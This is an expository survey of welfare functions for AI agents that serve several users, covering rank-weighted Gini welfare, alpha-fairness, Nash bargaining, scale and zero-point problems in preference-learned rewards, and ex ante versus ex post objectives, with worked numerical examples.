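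A fixed rate also tends to produce all-or-nothing choices. Suppose the agent can divide its time between P and Q. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it spends all its time at Q. If it could keep trading past Q on the same terms, it would stop only when both users had 3.67. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the rate is 1.5 and the agent spends all its time at P. It switches to Q when the larger weight passes two thirds. An alpha-fair agent instead moves gradually towards Q as α rises.

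### Choosing without knowing who one will be

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) argues for weighting by rank. It starts from a thought experiment that John Harsanyi and John Rawls made famous. Someone must choose between distributions without knowing which person they will be. If the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected well-being, the best distribution is the one with the highest average, which is P. Harsanyi used this reasoning to defend utilitarianism.

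Buchak keeps the equal chances but changes the theory of rational choice. In her risk-weighted theory, the chooser starts with the lowest possible result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a number that depends on the probability of getting it. Under P, the chooser is sure of at least 1 and has a 50 percent chance of 8 more. A risk-neutral chooser values this at 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. A risk-avoidant chooser gives the 50 percent chance less weight, say 0.3, and values P at 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4, which is also P's generalized Gini score.

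The argument also needs a reason to be risk-avoidant. Buchak appeals to the intuitive principle that when we take risks for another person, and nobody knows how much risk that person would accept, it is better to choose as a cautious but reasonable person would.

A simple risk-avoidant rule squares the probabilities. A chance of one half then counts as one quarter, so the weights for two people are 3/4 and 1/4. For three people they are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Multiplying the mean by one minus the Gini index gives the same weights.

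The resulting view differs from both egalitarianism and prioritarianism. In *Relative Priority* (2023), Buchak denies both that inequality is bad in itself and that benefits matter more at a lower absolute level. The accountant's interests weigh more because the accountant is worse off than the salesperson, and they would weigh just as much if both returns were 100 units higher.

Caution behind the veil can also lead to a prioritarian ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chooser who follows standard expected-utility theory but for whom a chance of gaining some well-being is less good than an equal chance of losing the same amount is bad. This chooser averages a concave function of well-being, as a prioritarian would. A designer who accepts the veil and favours caution therefore still has to decide whether to apply caution to the probabilities or to the levels of well-being.

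Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that Buchak's method goes wrong when the distributions themselves are uncertain. It can recommend an option that every rational person affected would reject, or one that is certain to produce a worse distribution. Squared probabilities can illustrate the second problem. Suppose a coin toss settles the outcome of each option:

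| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | (3, 3) | (20, 20) |
| Second option | (0, 8) | (19, 20) |

With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the first option scores higher on both heads (3 to 2) and tails (20 to 19.25). But a chooser who doesn't know the result of the toss or which person they will be faces four equally likely outcomes. Squaring gives these outcomes weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, and the second option then scores higher, by 7.31 to 7.25.

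Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that parties to a social contract should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. He concludes that the theory is less general than Buchak hopes. Despite both objections, a designer can still adopt rank weights because the results seem right, but can then no longer use the veil of ignorance to justify them.

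### When an unaffected person changes the answer

Rank weights violate separability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three people, Able, Baker and Rick, and weights of 3, 2 and 1. The choice affects only Able and Baker:

| Option | Able | Baker | Rick | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 100 | 70 | 390 |
| Second | 54 | 90 | 70 | 392 |
| First | 50 | 100 | 10 | 230 |
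| Second | 54 | 90 | 10 | 228 |

When Rick is at 70, Able is in last place, with a weight of 3. Able's gain of 4 then counts as 12, more than Baker's loss of 10, so the second option wins. When Rick is at 10, Rick is last and Able's weight falls to 2, so the gain counts as only 8 and the first option wins. The first option also wins if Rick is far ahead of the others, because Baker then has a weight of 2 and the loss counts as 20. The second option is better only while Rick is between 52 and 92.

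When welfare is a sum of curves, Rick's level doesn't affect which option is better. The first option is better at α = 1, and the second is better at α = 2.

A new user can therefore change how a shared agent treats the existing ones. Suppose the designer sets the weights by squaring probabilities. With two users, Q scores 3.5 and P scores 3. Then a lawyer joins with a return of 20 that neither policy affects. P now scores 5.78 and Q scores 5.56, so the agent moves its time back to sales leads. The accountant loses 2 units because somebody better off joined the team. If the lawyer's return had been 4, Q would have stayed ahead.

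The fault affects how the agent divides benefits, but it doesn't bring back levelling down, because P still beats R whoever else is on the list. But the designer has to decide who counts as a user, what happens when someone leaves, and how to set the weights for each size of group. The agent must also keep track of people its current choice can't affect. In their 2020 and June 2026 papers, Siddique and colleagues avoid these questions by assuming a fixed set of users.

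### Ancient Egypt and the asteroid

Parfit's best-known argument for separability was against the view that the best outcome has the highest average quality of life. On that view, whether it is bad to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because the better their lives were, the more likely a new life is to lower the average. Parfit thought that Egyptology could not be relevant to a decision about having children. The same objection applies to rank weights in a fixed population. If Rick lived in ancient Egypt, an archaeologist's discovery about him could reverse the choice between Able and Baker.

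The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks that how other people fare can matter even if they are far away. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. The inhabitants are much better off than people on every other planet in one version and much worse off in another, but their own well-being and the benefit they would receive are the same in both. Temkin argues that the travellers should be willing to make a larger personal sacrifice in the second version, because having less than everyone else is unfair to the inhabitants.

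Prioritarians can reply that the benefit has the same value in both versions. They can say the first version differs because people elsewhere need the minerals more and, regrettably, the asteroid can't reach them. This reply explains why the two versions feel different, but it doesn't lead to Temkin's conclusion. Anyone who accepts separability has to deny that the travellers should sacrifice more in the second version merely because other planets are richer.

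Generalized Gini welfare only partly matches Temkin's view. It gives the inhabitants more weight when they rank last, but the weight is the same whether they are slightly or far behind the planet ranked just above them. Someone who cares about the size of the disadvantage would need a different formula.

The Egyptology argument is most persuasive when the unaffected people are remote, so it is less persuasive for colleagues who share an agent. Adler's defence of separability, which rests on the strength of people's claims, still applies to these colleagues.

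### Training agents on rank weights

Under rank weights, an agent that chooses one step at a time can choose wrongly if it considers only future rewards. Suppose the worse-off user gets weight 0.8 and the better-off user gets 0.2. The first user has already received 10 and the second has nothing, and the last action can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). If the agent counts only these additions, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2, so it picks the even split. But the complete returns would be (15, 5) with the even split, which scores 7, or (10, 10) with the other action, which scores 10. In June 2026, Siddique and colleagues used this example to show why a learner should keep a running record of what each user has received.

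Such a record isn't always necessary. Siddique and colleagues proved in 2020 that when the welfare function applies to expected returns, some policy that ignores the past does as well as any other, although it may have to choose actions at random. The record helps a learner that would otherwise evaluate each action only by its future rewards.

In the June paper, Siddique and colleagues tested three learners: one without a record, one with a record, and one that also randomised its actions. Each learned a set of policies for different weights, so that people could choose among them later. The tasks were to manage populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat, to gather gold, gems and stones on a small grid, and to choose advertisements for seven products. They compared the learners with three existing methods for learning sets of policies, over five training runs each.

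The new learners had the highest welfare scores in all three tasks, and usually the smallest spread relative to the mean. In the gathering task, the randomising learner had a larger spread because it collected more in total and more of its best-supplied resource, but it had the highest welfare score. A variance penalty might have ranked that result lower. The comparison with the older methods is less informative because they had not trained on the welfare score. The "users" were also species, materials and products, so the experiments are weak evidence of how people would fare.

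In August 2026, Siddique and colleagues tried to add fairness to an agent that had already learned to maximise the sum, without retraining it. They trained a small separate network to estimate how much each action would add to generalized Gini welfare, given what each user had received so far. When the agent runs, these estimates raise or lower the probability of each action. For example, if one user has 10 and the other has 2, they raise the probability of giving the next unit to the user with 2.

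They tested this on the otters and abalone, on a maze with three kinds of resource, and on a farm with four crops that regrow at different speeds. In the first task, the steered agents protected the smaller population better than agents trained on Gini welfare from the start, and kept a competitive total. The farm was harder. Each cell below gives the total return, followed by the return from the worst-served crop, for three standard training methods:

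| Method | Trained on the sum | Steered afterwards | Trained on Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700.3; 0.01 | 804.1; 0.03 | 483.1; 52.12 |
| A2C | 599.8; 0.01 | 695.0; 0.02 | 613.5; 0.00 |
| DQN | 529.9; 0.09 | 638.9; 0.22 | 618.9; 0.05 |

Steering raised the total every time but left the worst-served crop with almost nothing. The original agents had trained to maximise that total, so the improvement shows that they had not learned to do it very well. The crop was probably neglected because the network estimates what will happen if the original agent takes over again after the next step. Reaching a distant crop takes several steps, and the original agent would turn back.

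Training PPO on Gini welfare substantially helped the worst-served crop but lowered the total by about 217 units. Training A2C and DQN on the same kind of objective did not substantially help that crop.

### Who ends up last

At the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in May 2026, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, criticised the whole approach of combining everyone's results into one score. Such a score, they argue, mixes up who is treated unequally with how much, and gives no assurance that people with equal claims will end up nearly equal. Their remedy is to maximise the total while limiting a new measure of inequity. The measure allows each person's result $x_i$ to differ from the mean by a fraction τ of the mean, and counts only the excess:

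$$e_i = \max\left(|x_i - \bar{x}| - \tau\bar{x},\ 0\right), \qquad H = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |e_i - \bar{e}|$$

A bar marks an average. During training, a penalty on H grows while H per person exceeds a budget and shrinks while H per person is below it.

They tested the constraint on four agents that share one server, adding it to several existing methods. SOTO is the method that Kumar and Yeoh also tested, here in its generalized Gini version, except that the constrained row doesn't specify which version it used:

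| Method | Server use | Lowest share | Highest share | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTO, generalized Gini | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 22.87 |
| SOTO with the constraint | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 17.90 |
| FEN | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 10.90 |
| FEN with the constraint | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 7.43 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| WQMIX with the constraint | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 9.08 |
| Random actions | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

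In the first row, one agent had the server almost to itself because training failed to find a much better policy, as also happened on the farm. Generalized Gini welfare doesn't favour this outcome: with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the outcome scores about 0.10, while half as much total work split equally among the four agents would score about 0.12.

With SOTO and FEN, the constraint made the agents' shares less unequal without reducing server use. The lowest share still never rose above 0.05, whereas dividing a fully used server equally would give each agent 0.25. With WQMIX, which trains the group on its total reward, the constraint more than doubled server use but halved the lowest share.

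A more basic problem with the measure is that H is zero for every pair of returns, including P, because two people are always equally far from their mean. With three people, (9, 1, 1) has an H of 1.78, or 0.59 per person, for any tolerance up to about 0.7, and (1, 1, 1) has an H of zero. A budget of 0.5 per person would forbid the first outcome and permit the second, so an agent could meet it by levelling down. Like welfare functions, H also stays the same when two people's results are swapped.

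The worry about identity still applies when an objective scores each run separately. If the shared agent delivers (9, 1) every week, it scores 3.4 each time with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. It gets the same weekly score if it alternates between (9, 1) and (1, 9), although the first pattern always leaves the accountant worse off. Applying the formula to running totals distinguishes the two patterns. After two weeks, (18, 2) scores 6.8 and (10, 10) scores 10. The record of past rewards that Siddique and colleagues give their learners would provide these totals if it carried over from one run to the next, and the objective would stay Pareto-monotone in the totals.

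## Setting the scale, the zero point and the strength of priority

Every objective described so far takes the returns as given. But we can't tell from the salesperson's 9 how big a unit is or what a return of zero would mean, and changing the unit or the zero point can change which policy an objective ranks first.

Suppose a designer adds 10 to every return, so that P = (9, 1) becomes (19, 11) and Q = (5, 3) becomes (15, 13). Moving from P to Q still lowers the salesperson's return by 4 and raises the accountant's by 2. But Nash welfare, which ranked Q first by 15 to 9, now ranks P first by 209 to 195. Adding any constant above 3 reverses the ranking in this way. As the constant grows, the ratio of the two returns gets closer to 1 and Nash welfare behaves more like the plain sum.

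Now suppose the designer keeps the zero point fixed and triples the salesperson's units. P becomes (27, 1) and Q becomes (15, 3). Nash welfare still ranks Q first, by 45 to 27. Generalized Gini welfare with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 narrowly ranked Q first before the change, but now ranks P first, by 8.8 to 6.6.

The table shows which changes never change an objective's ranking, provided that all factors are positive and that returns stay positive for Nash welfare and alpha-fairness.

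| Objective | Same factor for all | Same constant for all | Separate factors | Separate constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimum | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Generalized Gini | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nash welfare (α = 1) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Alpha-fairness, other α above 0 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sum of 1 − e^(−u) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mean − λ × range | Yes | Yes | No | No |
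| Mean − λ × variance | No | Yes | No | No |

The sum depends only on how much each person gains or loses, so adding a separate constant to each person's returns changes every policy's score by the same amount. Gini welfare also depends on who is worse off. If the accountant's returns all rise by 5, P becomes (9, 6), Q becomes (5, 8), and P scores higher, by 6.9 to 5.9. Alpha-fairness compares returns as proportions, which are meaningless without a genuine zero. The exponential curve in the table doesn't need a zero, but its ranking depends on the size of the unit. Among sums of curves, only the plain sum keeps the same ranking both when all returns are multiplied by a common factor and when a common constant is added to them. A designer who wants separability and priority for the worse off therefore has to justify the choice of either a unit or a zero.

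A mistake in setting the scale, the zero point or the strength of priority can send benefits to the wrong person, but it can't make a Pareto-monotone objective reward levelling down. Anyone who is better off under P than under R = (1, 1) is still better off after any of these settings change, so the objective still ranks P above R.

### A zero based on what people could get elsewhere

Nash's bargaining solution, which *S2T-RLHF* (2026) presents for use in training language models, offers a meaningful zero point. It measures each party's gains from a disagreement point, which is what that party would get without a deal. Adding a constant to someone's returns shifts their disagreement point by the same amount, so their gains don't change, and the ranking stays the same under all four changes in the table.

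The drawback is that people with good alternatives get more. Suppose the salesperson could get 4 without the shared agent and the accountant could get nothing. P then gives them gains of 5 and 1, and Q gives them gains of 1 and 3, so P has the higher product, 5 against 3. This may be reasonable between partners who are free to leave, but it is poorly suited to helping the worse off. The designer also has to exclude outcomes below the disagreement point, because two losses multiply to a positive score.

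### Rewards learned from comparisons

The zero is a practical problem for language models, because developers seldom have a direct measure of how well an answer serves someone. They usually show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to the choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that someone prefers answer y to answer y′ as

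$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Here r is the reward. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a constant added to both cancels. Between answers P and Q, the salesperson would choose P 98 percent of the time and the accountant would choose Q 88 percent of the time. The formula predicts the same choices if every reward is 10 higher. More comparisons therefore can't show which set of rewards is right, yet Nash welfare ranks Q higher with one set and P higher with the other. A concave transform of such rewards has no definite meaning until someone chooses a zero point.

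The constant can differ from one prompt to the next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which someone keeps or replaces an engine. Keeping it is worth 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, but the rewards recovered from a model trained on preferences are 0.24 and 0.30. The recovered difference between keeping and replacing is exactly right at each mileage, but keeping the engine wrongly has a higher reward at high mileage than at low mileage.

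Comparisons fix a unit, because a difference of 1 always means a 73 percent chance of choosing the better answer. But this unit measures how consistently someone chooses. If a careful accountant and a hasty one have the same amount at stake, the careful one will appear to have more.

Pooling everyone's choices and fitting a single reward, as many developers do to avoid comparing people, still weighs people against each other. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the pooled reward ranks each answer by its Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

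*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses two groups of users to show that pooling gives little weight to strong preferences. Suppose 70 percent of users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, and the other 30 percent prefer B by 10. On average, A is worse by 2.3 units. But A wins about 51 percent of comparisons, so the pooled model scores it higher. If the minority preferred B by 1,000 units, the result would hardly change.

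Aouad and colleagues propose fitting the reward with a different loss function. They prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with personas modelled on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 percent. The method would still choose A in the two-group example, where utilities are not symmetric. A ranking by average utility is also enough only for maximising the sum, because a concave transform needs each person's own utility level.

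### How researchers set a common scale

Keeping each group's comparisons separate at least makes the choice of welfare function explicit. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons can't distinguish the three answers. With a separate reward model for each half, Nash welfare is highest for B, the compromise.

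Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to everyone's rewards to keep them positive. They acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different best policy, and their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen. The compromise also depends on giving both halves the same constant. Adding 1 to only the second half's rewards would leave every comparison unchanged, but A would then give the two halves 1 and 1, and B would give them 0.5 and 1.5, so A would win with a product of 1 against 0.75.

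The constant also limits how much priority the worse off can get. In Zhong and colleagues' model, it must be larger than the magnitude of any reward, positive or negative, that the rest of the formula can produce. If it is twice the largest such magnitude, nobody's reward can be more than three times anyone else's, and the exchange rate under Nash welfare cannot exceed three to one.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) starts with even less information, because it infers people's rewards from their preferred behaviour, which reveals neither the unit nor the zero point. It rescales each person's returns so that their worst possible policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. If P, Q and R were the only policies, their scores would be (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 0).

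A designer who stopped there and applied a welfare function would run into three problems:

- Nash welfare gives both P and R a score of zero, so it no longer distinguishes a levelled-down policy from the original.
- The result depends on options that nobody would choose. The sum of the rescaled returns favours Q by 1.5 to 1. If the agent could also corrupt the accounts, with returns of (1, −7), P would become (1, 0.8) and win by 1.8 to 1.5.
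- Everyone's range counts equally, so a user with a trivial preference has as much influence as one whose livelihood is at stake.

Alamdari and colleagues go further and use only ranks. For each person, they score a policy by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. One of their rules, adapted from the Borda count, adds up these shares. It needs no unit or zero point, and any gain for one person raises the total. But rank doesn't measure how much someone gains or loses, so the rule can't give more weight to a severe loss than to a mild one that lowers the person's rank by the same amount.

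A coin toss can also serve as the zero point. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's welfare relative to choosing randomly between two options. Always choosing P over Q gives the salesperson 2 more than a coin toss would and the accountant 1 less. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, but Wojtowicz and colleagues don't take logarithms. They maximise the sum of welfare subject to limits on harm. If nobody may be more than 0.5 below the coin toss, the agent chooses P three quarters of the time.

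Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply the transform to a quantity that already has a scale. They use AI models to predict what different people would prefer, then decide which people's predicted answers to replace with real ones. A person's score is 1 minus the average squared error in the labels that represent them, so perfect labels score 1. They add 0.5 to each score and compare a plain average with a setting equivalent to α = 6 that also gives members of a chosen group double weight.

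Even on this scale, the added constant of 0.5 matters. For two people with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, it lowers the exchange rate at α = 6 from 11.4 to about 4.3. With the stronger priority and human answers for 20 percent of comparisons, the trained models closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap in predictive performance between training on AI labels alone and training on the true labels. But the measure is how accurately the data represent someone, and a person whose preferences are well represented can still fare badly under the resulting policy.

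Fitting a separate model for each person also requires enough data from each one. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compares methods by the average, the minimum and the geometric mean of users' utilities. When feedback was sparse, a few reward models shared by similar users could do better than one model per user. Grouping users reduces the noise in the estimates but hides differences within each group.

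### Is priority just another scale?

John Broome objects that a prioritarian may be a utilitarian who measures well-being on a different scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two scales assign different sizes to people's gains and losses, so the choice between them needs independent support.

In the move from P to Q, the salesperson loses 4 and the accountant gains 2 on the original scale, whereas on the logarithmic scale the salesperson loses 0.59 and the accountant gains 1.10. A utilitarian who uses logarithms and a prioritarian who uses the original scale with α = 1 both choose Q, but they disagree about how the gain compares in size with the loss. The utilitarian believes that the accountant gains nearly twice as much as the salesperson loses, while the prioritarian believes that the accountant gains half as much but that this gain matters more than the loss.

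Evidence can help settle which of them has the right scale. Going from 1 to 3 is as big an improvement as going from 3 to 9 on the logarithmic scale, but only a third as big on the original scale. The accountant may have a view about which is right without having any opinion about how to treat the salesperson. Comparing one person's improvements with another's is harder, but utilitarians have to do that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that neither view is well defined without comparisons of differences in well-being.

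Broome's objection is stronger when there is no independent measure. The unit of a reward model reflects how consistently people choose, so applying a logarithm could correct the scale, give moral priority to the worse off, or do some of both. A designer can at least choose the unit and the zero point, and record the reasons, before seeing which policy ranks highest under them.

### What each setting would take

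Once the scale is fixed, the strength of priority is easier to judge from a concrete trade than from the value of α. The table starts from P and gives, for each objective, the largest loss to the salesperson that the rise in the accountant's return would offset. The last column repeats the first calculation with 10 added to both returns.

| Objective | To give 0.1 | To give 1 | To give 0.1, starting from (19, 11) |
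|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Gini weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.23 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.29 | 2.31 | 0.13 |
| α = 1 | 0.82 | 4.50 | 0.17 |
| α = 2 | 4.05 | 7.36 | 0.29 |
| Minimum | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

For α = 1, the product of the two returns has to stay at 9, so if the accountant rises from 1 to 1.1, the salesperson can fall from 9 to 9/1.1 = 8.18, a loss of 0.82. For α = 2, the salesperson can fall to 4.95 for the same gain. Many people would consider this an extreme sacrifice for a small benefit. They should check the zero point before blaming α, because with the same α of 2, the salesperson can lose only 0.29 when both returns are 10 higher (last column).

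The objection is strongest against rules that give absolute priority to the worst off. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a group who all have a serious chronic illness. One of them, Darsh, also gets tension headaches and is slightly worse off than the rest. A pill can either stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else's illness. Leximin gives the pill to Darsh, no matter how many others it could cure.

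Alpha-fairness never gives one person absolute priority over a group of any size, but when α is above 1, one person's small loss can outweigh any gain to one other person. Suppose the accountant's return would fall from 1 to 0.9. At α = 1, the salesperson's return has to rise from 9 to 10 to make up for this. At α = 2, no finite gain for the salesperson is enough. The accountant's score, −1/u, falls by 1/9, while the salesperson's score rises by less than 1/9 because it always stays below zero. Eleven people who each went from 9 to 10 would still outweigh the loss. A designer who thinks that a large enough gain for one person should always be able to justify a small loss for another has a reason to keep α at 1 or below.

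### How much of the total fairness can cost

When the agent can mix policies and returns are non-negative, proportional fairness (the α = 1 case) also guarantees each of n people at least 1/n of the most they could get under any policy. Nobody can lose more than 100 percent by switching from the proportionally fair policy to another, and the percentage gains and losses can't add up to more than zero, so one person can gain at most n − 1 times their current return. In the proportionally fair mix of P and Q, (5.5, 2.75), the salesperson gets more than half of their maximum of 9, and the accountant gets more than half of their maximum of 3.

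In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis derived limits on how much fairness objectives can lower the total return. They assumed that the available returns form a convex set, as they do when the agent can mix policies, and that everyone has the same best possible return. For two people, proportional fairness then lowers the total by at most 8.6 percent from its highest possible value, and maximising the minimum lowers it by at most 11.1 percent. With ten people, the limits rise to 47 and 67 percent.

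These are worst cases, and actual losses may be much smaller. But the limits don't apply if some people can benefit much more than others. For example, the salesperson's best return is 9 and the accountant's is 3. Moving from P to the proportionally fair mix lowers the total from 10 to 8.25, a loss of 17.5 percent.

### Should priority stop at some level?

Sufficientarians accept priority for people who have too little but think this priority should end once someone has enough. Harry Frankfurt and Roger Crisp defended versions of this view. Crisp suggested that the threshold is the point where compassion ends, since we feel compassion for the poor but not for the rich merely because others are super-rich.

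This is a challenge to alpha-fairness, because its exchange rate depends only on the ratio of two returns. At α = 1, it permits taking up to 3 units from someone at 900 to give one unit to someone at 300, the same rate as between people at 9 and 3. If everyone above 100 lives very well, the first of these transfers is hard to justify by anyone's need.

Prioritarians reply that compassion may be a poor guide to fairness, or that concern for the worse off doesn't end at any threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which well-being is proportional to length of life and 100 years is enough. In one outcome, half the population lives for 300 years and the other half for 100. In another, everyone lives for 200. The totals are equal and everyone has enough, so sufficientarians of this kind must be indifferent between the two. Many people would prefer the equal outcome and would share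 out a life-prolonging drug to achieve it.

A strict threshold also makes the choice of policy sensitive to tiny changes. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia first compares outcomes by a concave sum that ignores well-being above the threshold, then breaks ties by the total well-being above it. With a threshold of 1, both users have enough under all three policies, so P is best because it has the largest total above the threshold. With a threshold of 1.01, the accountant falls 0.01 short under P, so Q is best, even though the salesperson gets 4 units less than under P.

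Pareto-monotonicity requires the tie-break. If a designer capped returns at a threshold of 3 and dropped the tie-break, (9, 1) and (3, 1) would get the same score, and the agent could waste 6 of the salesperson's units.

A gentler version applies a logarithm up to the threshold and continues it as a straight line with the slope it has there. People below the threshold then have finite priority, people above it have no priority over each other, and every gain still raises the score. However, equalizing transfers between people above the threshold don't count as improvements, which violates Pigou-Dalton.

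### Ways to choose alpha

One way to choose α is to ask people about lossy transfers. The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket, and asked how much leakage people would accept. If someone has k times as much as another person, and a respondent would take up to m units from the first to give one to the second, the implied value is

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln m}{\ln k}$$

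Suppose a respondent accepts a loss of at most 2 units to the better-off person for each unit the worse-off person gains. If the better-off person has three times as much, the implied α is about 0.63. One question isn't enough, because the respondent's answers might not fit the family. If the limit is still 2 when the better-off person has nine times as much, the implied α is 0.32, and a fixed exchange rate, as in generalized Gini welfare, describes the answers better. The questions also have to be about well-being, because answers about money already reflect its greater value to the poor, which would then be counted twice.

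We can test the answer on larger choices. Among the three policies, choosing Q over P requires an α of at least about 0.53. Choosing the city for Nagel's children, with (20, 10) instead of (25, 9), requires at least about 1.88. But if the same scale and zero apply to the shared agent, then with an α of 1.88 it would also take about 3.6 units from the salesperson to give the accountant 0.1. Someone who favours the city and rejects that trade has to revise one of those judgements, question the scale or give up the alpha family.

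Researchers can also ask people to choose a principle before they know how it will affect them. Laura Weidinger and colleagues did this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), with 2,508 participants in five studies. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group, some of whom were better placed than others. Those who didn't know their own position were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst off, and attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain the difference. They also mentioned fairness more often and were more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position.

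This supports giving some priority to the worse off, but it doesn't determine a value of α. Participants chose between broad principles, and a preference for helping the worst off over maximising the total is compatible with many exchange rates. A designer would learn more by combining the veil of ignorance with questions about lossy transfers.

A designer can also postpone choosing the strength of priority. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, presented by Kim, Moondra and colleagues at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, gives algorithms that find a small portfolio of policies, at least one of which is close to optimal for any strength of priority from the plain sum to the minimum. People can then compare a few concrete results instead of interpreting a parameter. If the shared agent's only options are P, Q and R, Q alone achieves at least 80 percent of the best equally distributed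 equivalent at every α, and P and Q together include an optimal policy for every α. The portfolio is computed for a single scale, so if the accountant's units are wrong, every policy in it may be wrong too.

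## Applying the transform before or after averaging over chance

After choosing the scale and the strength of priority, a designer still has to decide how to handle chance. The ex ante order averages each person's results over chance, then applies the welfare function to those averages. The ex post order applies the welfare function to everyone's results in each possible outcome, then averages the scores over chance.

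Let $G_i$ be the total reward that person i actually receives in one run. The return used so far is the average of $G_i$ over chance. The two objectives are

$$\text{ex ante: } W\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G_1], \ldots, \mathbb{E}[G_n]\bigr) \qquad\quad \text{ex post: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[W(G_1, \ldots, G_n)\bigr]$$

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the ex ante objective "scalarised expected returns" and the ex post objective "expected scalarised returns" (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*). Scalarising a list means turning it into one number, and each name, read from right to left, gives the order of the steps.

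The order can change the agent's choice. Let W be the geometric mean, and suppose the shared agent can toss a fair coin that gives the salesperson and the accountant either (9, 1) or (1, 9). The toss scores 5 ex ante, because each person expects 5, but 3 ex post, because both outcomes have a geometric mean of 3. The alternative, Q = (5, 3), is certain, so it scores 3.87 either way. The agent therefore tosses the coin if it maximizes the ex ante score and chooses Q if it maximizes the ex post score.

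For the plain sum, the order makes no difference. For any concave welfare function, the ex post score (transform, then average) is never higher than the ex ante score (average, then transform). Generalized Gini welfare gives equal scores if chance never changes how people rank, because it is a weighted sum when the ranking is fixed. Under alpha-fair welfare with alpha > 0, the two scores differ if even one person's result is uncertain.

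### When everyone expects less

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) explain their choice of the ex post order in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* with a smaller example. A random policy gives two users either (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, while a certain policy always gives both users 0.5 − ε, where ε is a positive number. Each user expects ε more from the random policy. But both of its outcomes contain a zero, so its expected Nash welfare is 0, and the ex post order favors the certain policy for every ε below 0.5. At ε = 0.4, choosing the certain policy reduces each user's expected payoff by four fifths, from 0.5 to 0.1.

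The geometric mean is an extreme case because a single zero makes the whole mean zero. The sum of square roots is Pareto-monotone even at zero, but has a milder form of the same problem. Both outcomes of the coin score 1, and the certain policy scores $2\sqrt{0.5-\varepsilon}$, which is above 1 for every ε below 0.25. Maximizing the expected score of a Pareto-monotone function can therefore select a policy that is worse in expectation for everyone, by almost half in this case.

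In every run, the choice benefits whoever would have lost the toss, who gets 0.5 − ε instead of nothing, so it isn't levelling down in the usual sense. If a policy leaves someone worse off and nobody better off in every outcome, a Pareto-monotone function gives it a lower score whether the transform is applied before or after averaging. But the ex post objective protects people's returns only within each outcome, not their expected returns. This is one of several gaps in the Pareto guarantee that matter when testing a trained agent.

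### Fair on average, unfair every time

The ex ante order has the opposite fault. It can count a policy as fair when every run is unfair, which is why Fan and colleagues rejected it. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) accept this order in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, and one of their examples has the same structure. An agent chooses between actions worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to two users, and maximises the lower of their expected returns. Among policies that depend only on the current state, the best one picks each action half the time. If the agent acts only once, one user is certain to get nothing.

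Cousins and colleagues then add a compromise action worth (2/3, 2/3), and the agent always takes it. This choice is the same under either order, because each user expects more from the compromise than from a coin toss. If the compromise were worth (0.49, 0.49), an ex ante agent would go back to tossing the coin.

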